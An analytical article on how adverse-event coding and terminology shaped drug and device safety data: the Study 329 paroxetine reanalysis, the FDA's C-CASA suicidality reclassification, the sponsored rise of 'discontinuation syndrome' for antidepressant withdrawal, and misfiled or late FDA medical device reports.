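Two other choices in the article made the pattern harder to see, and neither depended on ADECS. Keller and colleagues listed only events that affected more than 5% of patients. Le Noury and colleagues note that if coders spread agitation across "agitation", "anxiety", "nervousness", "hyperkinesis" and "emotional lability", a problem in over a tenth of patients could drop out of such a list. The article also grouped psychiatric events under "nervous system" with headache and dizziness, which are common in everybody. That group had 115 events on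 paroxetine and 65 on placebo. Without headache and dizziness, the counts are 61 and 15, and the ratio rises from less than two to about four.

To check whether the company's list of verbatim terms was complete, Le Noury and colleagues then needed the case report forms, which investigators fill in for each patient. GSK provided all 275 sets, about 77,000 pages, but only through a remote desktop that showed one page at a time and allowed no printing. Reviewing a third of the sets took about a thousand hours. The team chose 93 patients, 85 who had withdrawn from the trial and eight others they knew had become suicidal. At least 1,000 pages were missing, and the team could find no pattern in which ones.

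The forms for the 31 paroxetine patients in this sample contained 159 adverse events, of which the company's list had 136. The forms for the 22 placebo patients contained 77, of which the list had 67. The list was therefore missing 14% of the events on paroxetine and 13% on placebo, and such similar rates look like ordinary carelessness. However, 12 of the 23 missing paroxetine events were psychiatric, compared with four of the ten on placebo. These numbers are small, and the team selected these patients because something had gone wrong, so we can't infer much about the other 182. The missing events do show that even careful recoding of a company's list cannot recover events that nobody copied onto it.

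### The original authors' objections

Nine of the original authors, including Keller, sent a letter to the press in the week the reanalysis came out. Healy (2015) published it with his response in *Study 329*, a post on his website. The nine agreed that MedDRA was a meaningful advance, but said it "was not available when our study was done" and that they had followed the FDA's approach at the time. They wrote that they were not surprised someone could do better with 15 years of refinements, and that this was not a valid criticism of the study.

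They are right about the dates, since the last patients had enrolled about two years before MedDRA's first release. But the problem was visible without MedDRA, because the investigators had described suicidal thoughts and behaviour in plain words. The authors could have used those words in the article however the events were coded in the database.

Their second objection is stronger. Le Noury and colleagues had declined to run any statistical tests on harms, and the original authors complained that this set a strict standard for showing that a drug works and hardly any for showing that it does damage. Healy replied that trials are designed around their main measure of benefit and are never large enough to test harms properly, so a non-significant result shouldn't count as reassurance. Both points seem correct to me, and anyone can check them against the actual figures.

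Chance alone would produce a gap at least as wide as the article's five against one about 21% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small numbers. The figure is about 7% for the trial report's seven against one and about 2% for the recoded 11 against two. If all three disputed patients were on paroxetine and we drop them, the last figure rises to about 10%. One trial of this size could raise a suspicion about suicidal behaviour, and a fairly strong one after recoding, but it could not confirm it.

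The original authors sent a longer letter to the BMJ, which had published the reanalysis. They alleged bias and a lack of blind ratings, and said the reanalysis team had relabelled emotional lability as suicidality. Jureidini, Healy and colleagues (2016) answered in another *Study 329* post that both coders had been blind to treatment. They wrote that the phrase "emotional lability" came from the company's coders, while the people who interviewed the adolescents had described suicidal thoughts and behaviour. They accepted that some coding is unavoidably uncertain and that GSK could reasonably argue for different terms in places. They had put their data online so that others could try the coding themselves.

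The reanalysts have the stronger case on blinding and on the source of the phrase, but members of their team had competing interests. Healy had been an expert witness for plaintiffs in cases about paroxetine, and a law firm had paid Jon Jureidini, another member of the team, to analyse documents for a class action over Study 329. GSK's predecessor had funded the original trial. Blind coding and open data are reasonable protections against bias on either side, and the 2001 article gave readers no comparable way to check its terms.

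### The FDA's independent reclassification

The FDA wanted to pool the paediatric trials of nine drugs because a single trial could not show whether antidepressants in general made young people suicidal. It soon found that the trials' labels were unreliable. The concern began with one trial in which suicidal events were coded as "emotional lability". When reviewers looked at studies of the other drugs, they also found the opposite error. In one case, a girl had slapped herself in the face, and her record called it a suicide attempt. Such errors could make the pooled result show a false risk or miss a real one.

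The FDA commissioned a team at Columbia University, including the psychologist Kelly Posner, to reclassify the events. The team wrote the Columbia Classification Algorithm of Suicide Assessment (C-CASA), which has eight categories, each with a definition and examples. A suicide attempt requires self-injury and at least some intent to die. Separate categories cover suicidal thoughts, preparations for an attempt, self-injury without suicidal intent, and self-injury where the intent is unknown. The guidelines also explain when a rater can infer intent to die from the circumstances if the patient did not state it or denied it.

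The work drew on 25 trials with 4,562 patients aged six to 17. The manufacturers first searched their databases for words suggesting self-harm and found 114 possibly suicidal events. The FDA and the Columbia team then added all accidental injuries, overdoses and serious adverse events, which brought the total to 427. The wider pool made it possible to find suicidal events that had been mislabeled, and it meant that raters could not assume every case was suicidal.

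The manufacturer wrote a narrative of each event from the case report forms and other sources, such as hospital records. The FDA removed the names of the drug and the company, the patient's diagnosis and treatment group, and every other medication. The Columbia team removed the company's preferred terms and the investigators' labels. Three of nine outside experts on suicide then classified each event independently. If they disagreed, they reviewed the event again and, if necessary, discussed it. If they still could not agree, the event would have been classified as indeterminate.

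The experts identified 128 possibly suicidal cases, compared with the companies' 114. They added 26 that the companies had labelled as something else and removed 12. Half of the additions were suicidal thoughts, and only one was a suicide attempt. In one added case, an 11-year-old had held a knife to his wrist and threatened to hurt himself, and the company had labelled this "exacerbation of major depressive disorder". The case was found only because he had been admitted to hospital, which made it a serious adverse event. Nine of the 12 removals were self-injury without suicidal intent.

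The number of suicide attempts changed much more. The companies had classified 78 events as attempts. The experts rejected 45 of these and added one that the companies had not counted, which left 34.

These two kinds of error probably have different origins. The 26 missed cases had been given misleading labels in the trials. The inflated number of attempts came later, when the FDA asked the companies to pick out the suicide attempts but didn't define the term. By then a company had good reason to fear looking evasive, and calling a doubtful case an attempt was the cautious choice. That choice was also against the company's commercial interest, so self-interest cannot fully explain the bad labels, and the lack of a definition explains a good deal.

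Posner later said that companies had misclassified one-third of suicidal events, according to *CNS Clinical Trials* (2010), the Institute of Medicine's summary of a workshop on the subject. The fraction seems to be the 38 changed cases divided by the original 114. This calculation is slightly odd, because 26 of the 38 were never among the 114. It also leaves out most of the disputed attempts, which stayed in the pool under a milder category.

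The experts agreed with one another much more closely than they agreed with the companies. Before any discussion, all three raters chose the same category for 366 of the 427 events, or 86%. The median intraclass correlation, a measure of consistency between raters on which 1 is perfect, was 0.89. Experts in suicide might share habits of judgement, so the FDA ran its own audit. Two paediatricians, a pharmacist and a psychiatrist from its staff took the same training and classified 15% of the narratives, with extra difficult ones deliberately included. They matched the experts on 89%, with a kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.84. Kappa between the companies and the experts was only 0.53 for suicide attempts and 0.77 for the broader question of whether an event was possibly suicidal at all.

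These figures are good, and much better than those of the Norwegian coders, who worked from ambiguous reports. But the comparison favors C-CASA, because its raters had a whole narrative and only eight categories to choose from. High agreement also shows only that people can apply the definitions consistently; the narratives could still be incomplete.

### The effect on the FDA's estimate

When the FDA used the experts' classifications instead of the company labels, its estimate of the risk for depressed young patients fell and the margin of error narrowed. Correcting the labels therefore made these drugs as a group look somewhat safer, but it did not eliminate the risk. At the workshop, Thomas Laughren of the FDA reported that the odds of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents were 2.2 times as high on an antidepressant as on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 3.6).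 Spielmans and colleagues give an odds ratio of 1.71 (1.14 to 2.77). The figures may differ because the FDA ran more than one analysis, but both intervals lie above 1.

In October 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, about suicidal thoughts and behaviour in young people taking antidepressants. None of the patients in the paediatric trials had died by suicide, and Laughren stressed that the analysis could not support any conclusion about completed suicides.

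Correcting the labels gave a more worrying result for paroxetine alone. GSK later had reviewers go through the adverse events in its paediatric trials without knowing which patients had taken the drug. According to Spielmans and colleagues, they found suicide-related events in 3.4% of patients on paroxetine and 0.9% on placebo, a statistically significant difference. The suicide items on the depression questionnaires in the same trials showed no difference between the groups. Because the harm was visible only in the adverse event records, it was especially important to label those events correctly.

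Recoding events with C-CASA could not correct for bias in which events were recorded in the first place. Patients on an active drug tend to have more side effects, so they talk to the trial doctor more often and have more chances to mention suicidal thoughts. Laughren argued that this bias should operate at every age, whereas the risk fell steadily as patients got older. He also pointed out that the association was stronger for suicidal behaviour than for suicidal thoughts, while more frequent conversations with the doctor should produce the reverse. These are good arguments, though they don't rule out some inflation of the figure for children.

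The manufacturers still ran the first search and wrote every narrative, and the experts never saw the original forms. If a company writer left out a detail, such as a remark about wanting to die, the experts could not learn of it. They also could not review events that had never been entered from the forms into the database, as had happened with some events in Study 329. Of the four tasks, the FDA had given outsiders the writing and assignment of terms and did the investigating itself, but the companies still held the records.

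The FDA later required C-CASA for trials of antidepressants in adults and of several other kinds of drug, including anticonvulsants. In a 2026 article for the Cato Institute, two people who co-wrote the resulting adult analysis say that blinded reviewers classified every event among 99,231 patients. For those under 25, the odds of a suicide attempt were 2.3 times higher on an antidepressant than on placebo. The Columbia team also turned its categories into interview questions, so that investigators could ask about suicidal thoughts during a trial and record the answers in standard terms from the start.

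### Misleading coding and the question of intent

"Emotional lability" was a misleading name for a suicide attempt, whatever the company's reasons for using it. The evidence is mixed on whether anyone chose the term to hide the risk.

Some of the evidence points away from a deliberate scheme, at least at the coding stage. Narratives from the adult trials show that the company's coders also used "emotional lability" for patients on placebo. Several of those events date from 1993, before Study 329 had enrolled anyone. If the coders filed them at around that time, the practice cannot have been a response to bad results in adolescents. The coding dictionary, ADECS, may not have offered a better term. In his reply to the original authors, Healy asked whether it required coders to use "emotional lability" for suicidal events or gave them another option, and said he would love to see a copy. GSK's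 search rules list "overdose" and "intentional overdose" as preferred terms, so coders had an alternative for some events. The rules list no such term for suicidal thoughts or suicide attempts, though if one had existed, it would have been the natural place to begin the search.

The company's dictionary had no proper place for suicidal behaviour, which excuses the coders more than the company. A manufacturer of antidepressants could have been expected to notice the gap. It also had the verbatim terms all along and could have read them without a new dictionary.

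Evidence of intent is stronger for other parts of the story. Healy describes an internal document in which the company accepted that neither Study 329 nor another trial, Study 377, had shown that paroxetine worked in minors. He says the company planned, for commercial reasons, to portray the drug as effective by publishing the good parts of Study 329. Healy is a partisan in this dispute, and the document concerns the drug's benefits, not how to code its harms. The 2016 paper *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD) within the Context of the Trial Reporting System* recounts that New York's attorney general sued GSK for consumer fraud in 2004, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported trial data.

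In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026). The charges included unlawful promotion of paroxetine for adolescents, and the company was also alleged to have helped prepare and distribute a misleading journal article. The charges concerned marketing and publication, and the settlement did not establish that anyone chose a preferred term to conceal suicide attempts. GSK told the reanalysts in 2013 that it did not accept that the article was "false, fraudulent or misleading", and that the article reflected the honest views of its authors.

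The 2001 article has not been retracted. Its journal attached an expression of concern in 2025, shortly after a lawyer who had represented bereaved families sued the journal's owner and its publisher to force a retraction. Peter Doshi, an editor at the BMJ, called the notice "devoid of detail" in Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). A judge dismissed the suit in March 2026 because the lawyer lacked standing, and did not rule on whether the article was misleading. The journal's review was still open that April, nearly 25 years after the article was published.

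## Antidepressant withdrawal and the term discontinuation syndrome

People who stop taking an antidepressant sometimes become dizzy, nauseous, irritable or sleepless, and some feel brief sensations like electric shocks. Doctors had long called this withdrawal. From 1997 many began to call it "discontinuation syndrome", a term that spread partly through meetings that drug companies paid for. Unlike the misleading term that the company testing paroxetine used for individual events in its own trials, "discontinuation syndrome" renamed a whole condition, and doctors used it with their patients.

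The dispute mostly concerns the selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), which include paroxetine, sertraline (Zoloft) and fluoxetine (Prozac), and close relatives such as venlafaxine.

### Two sponsored meetings

The term appeared in one 1993 article about patients with panic disorder who had stopped taking the SSRI fluvoxamine, and did not appear again until 1997. On 17 December 1996, a panel of seven doctors met at a closed symposium in Phoenix, Arizona. Eli Lilly, the manufacturer of fluoxetine, sponsored the symposium and the journal supplement that published its papers in 1997.

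The panel had good reason to meet, since reports of the symptoms were increasing, many doctors did not know about them, and researchers had no agreed definition. Schatzberg, Haddad and colleagues (1997), in *Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitor Discontinuation Syndrome*, proposed a definition and argued that the condition was distinct from withdrawal, but their conclusion still refers to "withdrawal symptoms".

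Wyeth, which made venlafaxine, paid for a second meeting in New York in April 2004. The Stanford psychiatrist Alan Schatzberg chaired it, as he had the first, and all six panel members disclosed financial ties to drug companies. In the supplement that followed, *The Nature of the Discontinuation Syndrome Associated With Antidepressant Drugs* (Shelton, 2006) recommended that doctors avoid the word "withdrawal", particularly with patients. Shelton complained that even the FDA had used it. The panel's joint recommendations, published in *Antidepressant Discontinuation Syndrome* (Schatzberg, Blier and colleagues, 2006), told clinicians to emphasise that the symptoms do not indicate addiction or dependence.

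A search of three medical databases for 1993 to 2018 found 183 publications that used "discontinuation syndrome" for SSRIs, and the number per year grew markedly after each supplement. The timing and later authors' use of the 1997 definition both suggest that the meetings helped spread the term. Shelton repeated that definition almost word for word nine years later.

The count cannot show how much the sponsors contributed to the growth, because it covers only one of the two terms. Papers about "withdrawal" may have increased just as fast. British prescriptions for SSRIs had already risen by 134% between 1993 and the first supplement, so more people were stopping them. The count also includes articles that attack the term. A literature review in the same journal's regular July issue, *Discontinuation symptoms after treatment with serotonin reuptake inhibitors* (1997), also proposed an "antidepressant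 discontinuation syndrome". A better test would compare the two terms year by year and check which papers cite the supplements.

Still, a sponsored panel is a quick way to introduce a term. The MedDRA dictionary's medical officers must approve a new term, but a panel needs only a journal willing to publish its definition. Researchers then need a definition to study the condition, and the panel's is the obvious one to cite.

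### What Lilly stood to gain

Fluoxetine's half-life, the time the body takes to clear half of a dose, is more than three days, compared with 21 hours for paroxetine, according to Schatzberg and colleagues. Stopping fluoxetine suddenly is therefore somewhat like reducing the dose gradually.

Lilly had a reason to publicise the symptoms, since they were worse with its competitors' drugs. But a name that suggested addiction would have hurt Prozac along with the rest, so "discontinuation" suited the company. The 1997 definition includes Lilly's product as an example of a longer-acting drug that can reduce the symptoms. In the same supplement, *Clinical management of antidepressant discontinuation* (Rosenbaum and Zajecka, 1997) advised gradual tapering for every drug in the group except fluoxetine.

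Lilly then funded a trial, which Rosenbaum, Fava and colleagues (1998) reported in *SSRI Discontinuation Syndrome*. Patients who had taken one of three drugs for months were secretly switched to placebo for five to eight days. Four or more new symptoms counted as the syndrome, and 66% of patients on paroxetine, 60% on sertraline and 14% on fluoxetine had it. The campaign group Social Audit compared this to testing how long three buckets hold water when two have small holes and one a pinhole. After a week, most of the fluoxetine was still in the patients' bodies. The trial therefore didn't show what happens when people stop fluoxetine for good, though it did show, as Social Audit accepted, what happens when they miss a few doses.

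Lilly had an interest in claiming that fluoxetine causes fewer of these symptoms, but the claim also has support from critics of the term "discontinuation syndrome." Fava and Cosci (2019) reject the term in *Understanding and Managing Withdrawal Syndromes After Discontinuation of Antidepressant Drugs* and agree with the claim. Wyeth could not advertise the same advantage for venlafaxine, which is one of the worst antidepressants to stop, but it probably had even more to gain from a mild-sounding name.

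### The five hallmark features

*Antidepressant Discontinuation Syndrome* (Schatzberg, 1997), the introduction to the first supplement, lists five features of the proposed syndrome. If the syndrome is a different condition from withdrawal, at least one of these features should be absent when people stop taking sedatives such as alcohol, barbiturates or benzodiazepines.

| Hallmark feature | Does sedative withdrawal have it too? |
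|---|---|
| Has no other cause | Yes |
| Follows abrupt stopping, missed doses or, less often, a lower dose | Yes |
| Is generally mild and short-lived, but can be distressing | Sometimes; it ranges from sweating and jitteriness to convulsions and death |
| Goes away if the patient restarts the drug or takes a similar one | Yes |
| Is milder with slow tapering or a longer-acting drug | Yes |

The 1997 panel partly acknowledged the overlap. It started from a researcher's criteria for benzodiazepine withdrawal and compared fluoxetine's advantage to that of longer-acting benzodiazepines.

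Only mildness might separate the two conditions, and it is a poor criterion. If a syndrome is mild and short by definition, doctors will attribute a severe or long case to something else. Shelton advised that a patient whose symptoms lasted more than three weeks had most likely relapsed and should probably restart the drug. Doctors following this advice would record two months of withdrawal as a relapse of depression, and would continue to believe that the syndrome is brief.

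Shelton's rule had some basis. In a review of 171 patients' charts, symptoms lasted 12 days on average and never more than 21. Shelton also told doctors to look for dizziness and shock-like sensations, which are not typical of depression. But the evidence on duration was limited and still is. Davies and Read (2019), in *A systematic review into the incidence, severity and duration of antidepressant withdrawal*, found only four studies that had calculated an average duration, with results of five days, ten days, 43 days and 79 weeks.

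### Addiction, dependence and informed consent

The panels wanted a separate name mainly because of what "withdrawal" suggests to most people, and the five features had little to do with it. They argued that the word brings to mind an alcoholic or heroin user who craves the drug and will do almost anything to get it. People who stop antidepressants do not behave like this. Yet in a survey of 2,003 people, 78% thought antidepressants were addictive, and only one in six thought depressed people should be offered them. Doctors who talked about "withdrawal" would confirm this mistaken belief and frighten patients away from a useful treatment. Shelton added that patients with diabetes also react badly if they suddenly stop insulin, but are not called addicts.

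Critics generally agree that antidepressants do not cause craving. The Canadian drug bulletin *Antidepressant withdrawal syndrome* (Therapeutics Initiative, 2025) accepts this but still calls "discontinuation syndrome" an understatement. In pharmacology, dependence means that the body has adapted to a drug and reacts when it is taken away, while addiction also involves craving and compulsive use. Critics argue that antidepressants can cause dependence without addiction, and that the usual name for the reaction is withdrawal. Nielsen, Hansen and Gøtzsche compared SSRIs with benzodiazepines and found that 37 of 42 withdrawal symptoms were described for both.

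The two sides were partly using "dependence" in different senses. DSM-IV, the American psychiatric manual in force during both meetings, used "substance dependence" for roughly what most people call addiction. The panels could fairly deny that antidepressants caused dependence in that sense, but a patient who could not stop without becoming ill might have found the denial misleading.

The critics also say that the softer word weakened informed consent. Patients should learn before their first prescription that the drug may be hard to stop, but in a survey of 1,829 people who had taken antidepressants, only 1% recalled being told about withdrawal effects. Horowitz, Hengartner and colleagues (2025), in *False reassurances based on inadequate data not helpful*, say that decades of guidance describing the symptoms as mild and brief left patients uninformed at the start and disbelieved when they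 later became ill.

The defenders are right about craving, but it does not follow that the word "withdrawal" should be avoided. The survey measured whether people thought antidepressants were addictive, not whether the word put anyone off treatment. A doctor can also explain in a sentence that withdrawal is possible without addiction. And patients can reasonably worry about being unable to stop, even if "addiction" is the wrong name for it.

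The critics have little direct evidence that the word itself caused the harm. The 2006 panel told doctors to explain the symptoms before treatment or early in it, so a doctor who followed the advice would have warned the patient, though in reassuring terms. The 1% figure probably reflects mostly doctors who did not raise the subject under any name. Researchers could test both sides' claims by giving patients leaflets that differ only in this word, then asking what they understood and whether they would take the drug.

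The public language may have been milder than some of the experts' own views. In *The Future of Withdrawal Studies Is Already Written*, Adele Framer, a patient advocate who had severe withdrawal from paroxetine, quotes a 2006 message in which Shelton called the syndrome "truly horrible" in some situations but added that almost all cases resolve. The article published that year described the syndrome as "more straightforward and manageable" than withdrawal.

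### How common and how severe

Estimates of how many people get symptoms after stopping antidepressants range from about one in twelve to more than half. Much of the difference comes from what researchers counted and how they asked.

| Source | What counted | After stopping the drug | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davies and Read | Any withdrawal effect, 14 studies | 56% | None subtracted |
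| Henssler and colleagues | At least one symptom | 31% | 17% after stopping placebo |
| Henssler and colleagues | Severe symptoms | 2.8% | 0.6% after stopping placebo |
| Moncrieff and colleagues | At least one symptom, measured systematically, five studies | 55% | None subtracted |

Davies and Read's review averaged studies that found rates of withdrawal symptoms from 27% to 86%. In four large studies, 46% of people with symptoms chose the most extreme severity rating. A British parliamentary group on prescribed drug dependence had commissioned the review, according to the National Elf Service's *Antidepressant withdrawal reviewing the paper behind the headlines*. The review's main weakness is that it included online surveys, which people who have had a bad experience are more likely to answer.

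Henssler, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Incidence of antidepressant discontinuation symptoms*, pooled 79 studies with 21,002 patients, including some who had stopped a placebo. They subtracted the rate of symptoms after stopping placebo from the rate after stopping antidepressants, which gave an estimate of about 15%. But the two rates came from partly different sets of studies, and when they compared groups within the same randomised trials, the difference was only 8 percentage points.

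In *Evidence on antidepressant withdrawal*, Moncrieff, Hobday and colleagues (2025), including Davies and Read, re-examined the studies behind the 31% figure. In 52 of the 62 groups, researchers had relied on general side-effect reports, open questions or a clinician's judgement, or had not explained their method. Most of the studies were company trials designed to test whether the drug worked. The team kept only the five studies in which researchers had asked about withdrawal systematically, and got 55%.

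The way researchers ask about symptoms affects how many patients report them. In Lilly's 1998 trial, 29% of patients taken off paroxetine mentioned dizziness unprompted, but 50% reported it when a clinician went through a checklist, according to figures that Social Audit reproduced. Checklists can also overcount. Baethge, Bschor and Henssler (2025), in *Double counting, double standards*, point to a trial in which 44% of patients reported checklist symptoms after stopping placebo. They also object that the reanalysis excluded 97% of their patients and ignored placebo results. The objection about placebo results is hard to answer, because headaches and poor sleep are common in the general population. The critics reply that a placebo patient's mild dizziness and a withdrawal patient's disabling dizziness each count as one symptom, so subtracting the placebo rate hides a difference in severity.

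The definition of "severe" makes an even bigger difference. Davies and Read's averages together imply that about 26% of people who stop have symptoms at the top of the scale, nine times Henssler's 2.8%. But Moncrieff and colleagues found that in 11 of the 19 studies behind the lower figure, "severe" meant that the patient had left the trial or had a serious adverse event, a formal category for outcomes such as death or admission to hospital. Someone who spent two weeks at home too dizzy to work might not count. Neither figure is a good estimate of how many people suffer badly.

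The largest review of randomised trials is more reassuring, though its conclusion goes further than its main result supports. *Incidence and nature of antidepressant discontinuation symptoms* (Kalfas, Tsapekos and colleagues, 2025) included 50 trials. Peter Haddad, who sat on both sponsored panels, co-wrote it. A week after stopping, patients had on average one more symptom on a 43-item checklist than the comparison groups. Since the syndrome requires four symptoms, the review concluded that the average was below the threshold for a clinically significant problem. But an average cannot show how many people reached the threshold. If a quarter of patients gained four symptoms and the rest gained none, the average would also be one. A smaller study, *Do withdrawal symptoms predict depression relapse after antidepressant cessation?* (2025), found four or more symptoms in 50% of those who stopped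 and 21% of controls, a difference of 29 percentage points with an uncertainty range from 8 to 72.

Nearly all these figures describe people who had taken the drugs for a short time. In Henssler's studies the average treatment lasted under six months, whereas over four million people in Britain have taken antidepressants for more than two years. Horowitz and colleagues cite a survey in which the odds of withdrawal were ten times as high among people treated for over two years as among those treated for under six months, but only 18% of the people invited answered it. Baethge and colleagues note that none of three recent meta-analyses found a statistically significant link between withdrawal and length of treatment, though trials with few long-term users are unlikely to detect one. Although nobody has a reliable figure for long-term users, an excess over placebo of around 8 to 15 in 100 seems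 reasonable for people who have taken an antidepressant for a few months, and perhaps a little low given how the trials collected symptoms.

Withdrawal has also long been hard to tell from relapse. Kalfas and colleagues found no link between stopping and depressed mood in five trials, and concluded that depression appearing later is a sign of relapse. However, Rey's *Results from largest review of its kind on antidepressant withdrawal symptoms* reports that 38 of their 50 trials followed people for two weeks at most. Unlike Kalfas and colleagues, a newer study reported in Swissinfo's *Stopping antidepressants can trigger withdrawal symptoms* (2026) emphasizes withdrawal, finding that people who feel unwell after stopping usually have withdrawal symptoms that pass.

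### Current usage in Britain and the United States

British institutions changed both the term and their description of the symptoms. NICE, which writes clinical guidance for the health service in England, used to call the symptoms "usually mild and self-limiting over about 1 week". In 2019 the Royal College of Psychiatrists adopted "withdrawal" and asked for NICE guidance and patient information to give more recognition to symptoms that can be severe and long-lasting for some people. That October, NICE revised its advice to acknowledge that symptoms sometimes last for months. The lower estimates of 2024 and 2025 have reopened the argument about severity, and Allan Young, one of Kalfas's co-authors, wants official guidance changed again. The word is less controversial. Imperial College London's announcement of the reassuring 2025 review mostly calls the symptoms "withdrawal", and Baethge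 and colleagues, who prefer "discontinuation", call both terms defensible.

American usage is mixed. "Antidepressant discontinuation syndrome" has been in the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual since 2013, and the association's depression guideline, as Fava and Cosci quote it, also refers to "discontinuation syndromes". But the association's own newspaper, Psychiatric News (2024), reported that about one in six people who stop an antidepressant have at least one "withdrawal symptom". The US National Library of Medicine, which indexes medical articles using its own controlled vocabulary, files Henssler's review under "Substance Withdrawal Syndrome", as it does the July 1997 article that proposed the new name.

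## Medical device reports sorted into death, injury and malfunction

The FDA receives over two million reports a year of suspected harm from medical devices, which range from surgical staplers to software that reads X-rays. Each manufacturer's report has an event type of death, injury, malfunction or other, a far shorter list than MedDRA's. The choice matters because death is the only category in which the FDA routinely reviews every report.

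### How a report reaches the FDA

The reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers, importers and "user facilities" such as hospitals are legally required to report. A hospital must tell both the FDA and the manufacturer about a death, but normally tells only the manufacturer about a serious injury, according to MedDeviceGuide's *FDA MAUDE database guide*. Doctors in private practice have no such duty, but they and their patients can report voluntarily. More than 95% of reports come from manufacturers, according to Schneider's *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (2025).

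If an infusion pump stops during treatment and the hospital tells the manufacturer, the manufacturer has 30 days to report to the FDA, or five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. According to *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*, the deadline for reporting a death is ten days in the European Union and 24 hours in China.

The company then chooses the event type. It should choose "death" if the pump may have caused or contributed to the patient's death, or if nobody knows why the patient died. Even if the patient was not harmed, the company must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again.

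The report also needs more detailed codes in seven groups: what went wrong with the device, which part was involved, the patient's symptoms, the consequences for the patient, how the manufacturer investigated, what it found, and what it concluded. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, maintains these codes, and the FDA holds the records. But the manufacturer usually assigns the codes and investigates its own device.

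### Deaths filed in other categories

Lalani and colleagues (2021), in *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports*, searched MAUDE for deaths that reporters had filed as something else. Their software searched reports from December 1991 to April 2020 for phrases such as "patient died" or "patient expired" and flagged 290,141 reports. Reporters had filed 151,145 of these as deaths and the other 138,996 as injury, malfunction or other, or without a category.

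A report can contain a matching phrase even if no one died, so the researchers read a random sample of 1,000 flagged reports that were not filed as deaths. In 23% of them (95% confidence interval 20% to 25%), the narrative described a patient's death. If the same share holds for all flagged reports outside the death category, about 31,552 of them describe deaths.

The study's other main figure, 17%, is the share of all the deaths found that reporters had put in another category:

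31,552 / (151,145 + 31,552) = 17%

About one death in six was therefore outside the category that the FDA reviews in full. The 23% is higher because it leaves out the 151,145 reports already classified as deaths.

Neither figure measures how often reporters broke the rules. The study counted any report whose narrative described a death, so some of the 31,552 were probably filed correctly. For example, if a patient with a faulty hearing aid dies in a car crash, the report can properly be classified as a malfunction. But the search could have missed deaths that reporters described in unusual words.

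Manufacturers can also fairly say that causation is often unclear, because many people who depend on a device are already very ill and the company may never get the device back or speak to the doctor. The FDA accounts for this in its rule by telling reporters to choose death when the cause is unknown, so uncertainty alone does not justify another category.

The FDA used finer labels in a separate summary programme, where a company could mark an event as a "malfunction where a patient death was reported", according to the FDA's *MDR Data Files*. MAUDE's event type has no such option, but the patient section of the record has an outcome field that includes death. Reviewing every report with a death in either field would be an easy improvement, as long as companies filled in the outcome field.

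### Reports that arrive late

Even a correctly labelled report gives little early warning if it arrives a year late. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) measured the time between when a manufacturer said it learned of an event and when the FDA received its first report. The study covered 4,432,548 reports that the FDA received from 3,028 manufacturers between September 2019 and December 2022.

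Companies sent 71% of the reports within 30 days, 4.5% between 31 and 180 days, and 9.1% after more than 180 days. The remaining 15.5% had missing or impossible dates. Among reports with usable dates, 84% were on time. BMJ Group's press release, *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, says that over 1.2 million reports missed the deadline, but this seems to include the 685,094 without usable dates. About 600,000 are known to be late.

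| Event type | Reports | Known to be late | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 13,587 | 1,004 | 7.4% |
| Injury | 1,552,268 | 198,051 | 12.8% |
| Malfunction | 2,866,693 | 401,442 | 14.0% |

Reports of deaths were late about half as often as reports of malfunctions, so companies seem to give them some priority. But among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those about the highest-risk class of device were late, compared with 6.9% for the lowest-risk class.

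Three companies, Becton Dickinson, Medtronic and Dentsply, sent 54.8% of all late reports. A single glucose monitor accounted for 7%, and all its late reports reached the FDA in the month when its manufacturer issued a recall. The manufacturer may have gone through its old complaints because of the recall, but the reports came too late to help the FDA decide whether a recall was needed.

Everhart and colleagues could not determine why reports were late. They suggest that some manufacturers may knowingly withhold information, while others may need time to verify an event and gather details. The second explanation is plausible but doesn't excuse much, since a company can report first and investigate later. According to an IMDRF coding guide (2026), a manufacturer can submit a fully coded report knowing only the device's name, because there are codes for insufficient information and pending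 results.

### Alternative summary reporting

For about two decades, the FDA kept many reports out of the public database. From 1997, its alternative summary reporting program let some manufacturers send quarterly summaries of certain events instead of individual reports. The events had to be well-known risks of the device. Deaths did not qualify, except for some sudden cardiac deaths in people who had had certain heart valves for at least five years. The FDA granted 108 exemptions from individual reporting under the program.

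The summaries went to the FDA in a format that did not fit MAUDE, and the public could not see them. KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm* reported that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into this internal collection since 2016. After seeing a surgical stapler malfunction, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski surveyed leading surgeons and found that more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. Kwazneski said "it seemed like a cover-up" when he learned where the reports had gone.

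In his 2019 *Statement on agency’s efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*, Jeff Shuren, director of the FDA's device centre, said the programme let staff review reports of familiar problems faster so that they could concentrate on new ones. This was a reasonable aim given the volume of reports, and the FDA did receive the summaries. But a surgeon choosing a stapler could not see them, and neither could a researcher checking whether a "well-known" problem was becoming more common. An FDA review of staplers eventually found more than 32,000 malfunctions, over 9,000 serious injuries and 366 deaths, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA shutters its alternative device report database*. The agency then proposed moving staplers into a higher-risk class.

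The FDA began winding down the programme in 2017, revoking many exemptions and requiring the remaining companies to file a "companion" report in MAUDE each quarter. According to RAPS's *FDA to end alternative summary reporting*, the agency said that nearly all the data since 2017 were in MAUDE, but a companion report gave only the total number of events and limited details. In the first nine months of 2018, the FDA still accepted more than 190,000 injury reports and 45,000 malfunction reports under the programme, according to data it gave to KFF Health News. It revoked the last exemptions, held by 13 manufacturers, in June 2019 and published the old files, which contain over six million records.

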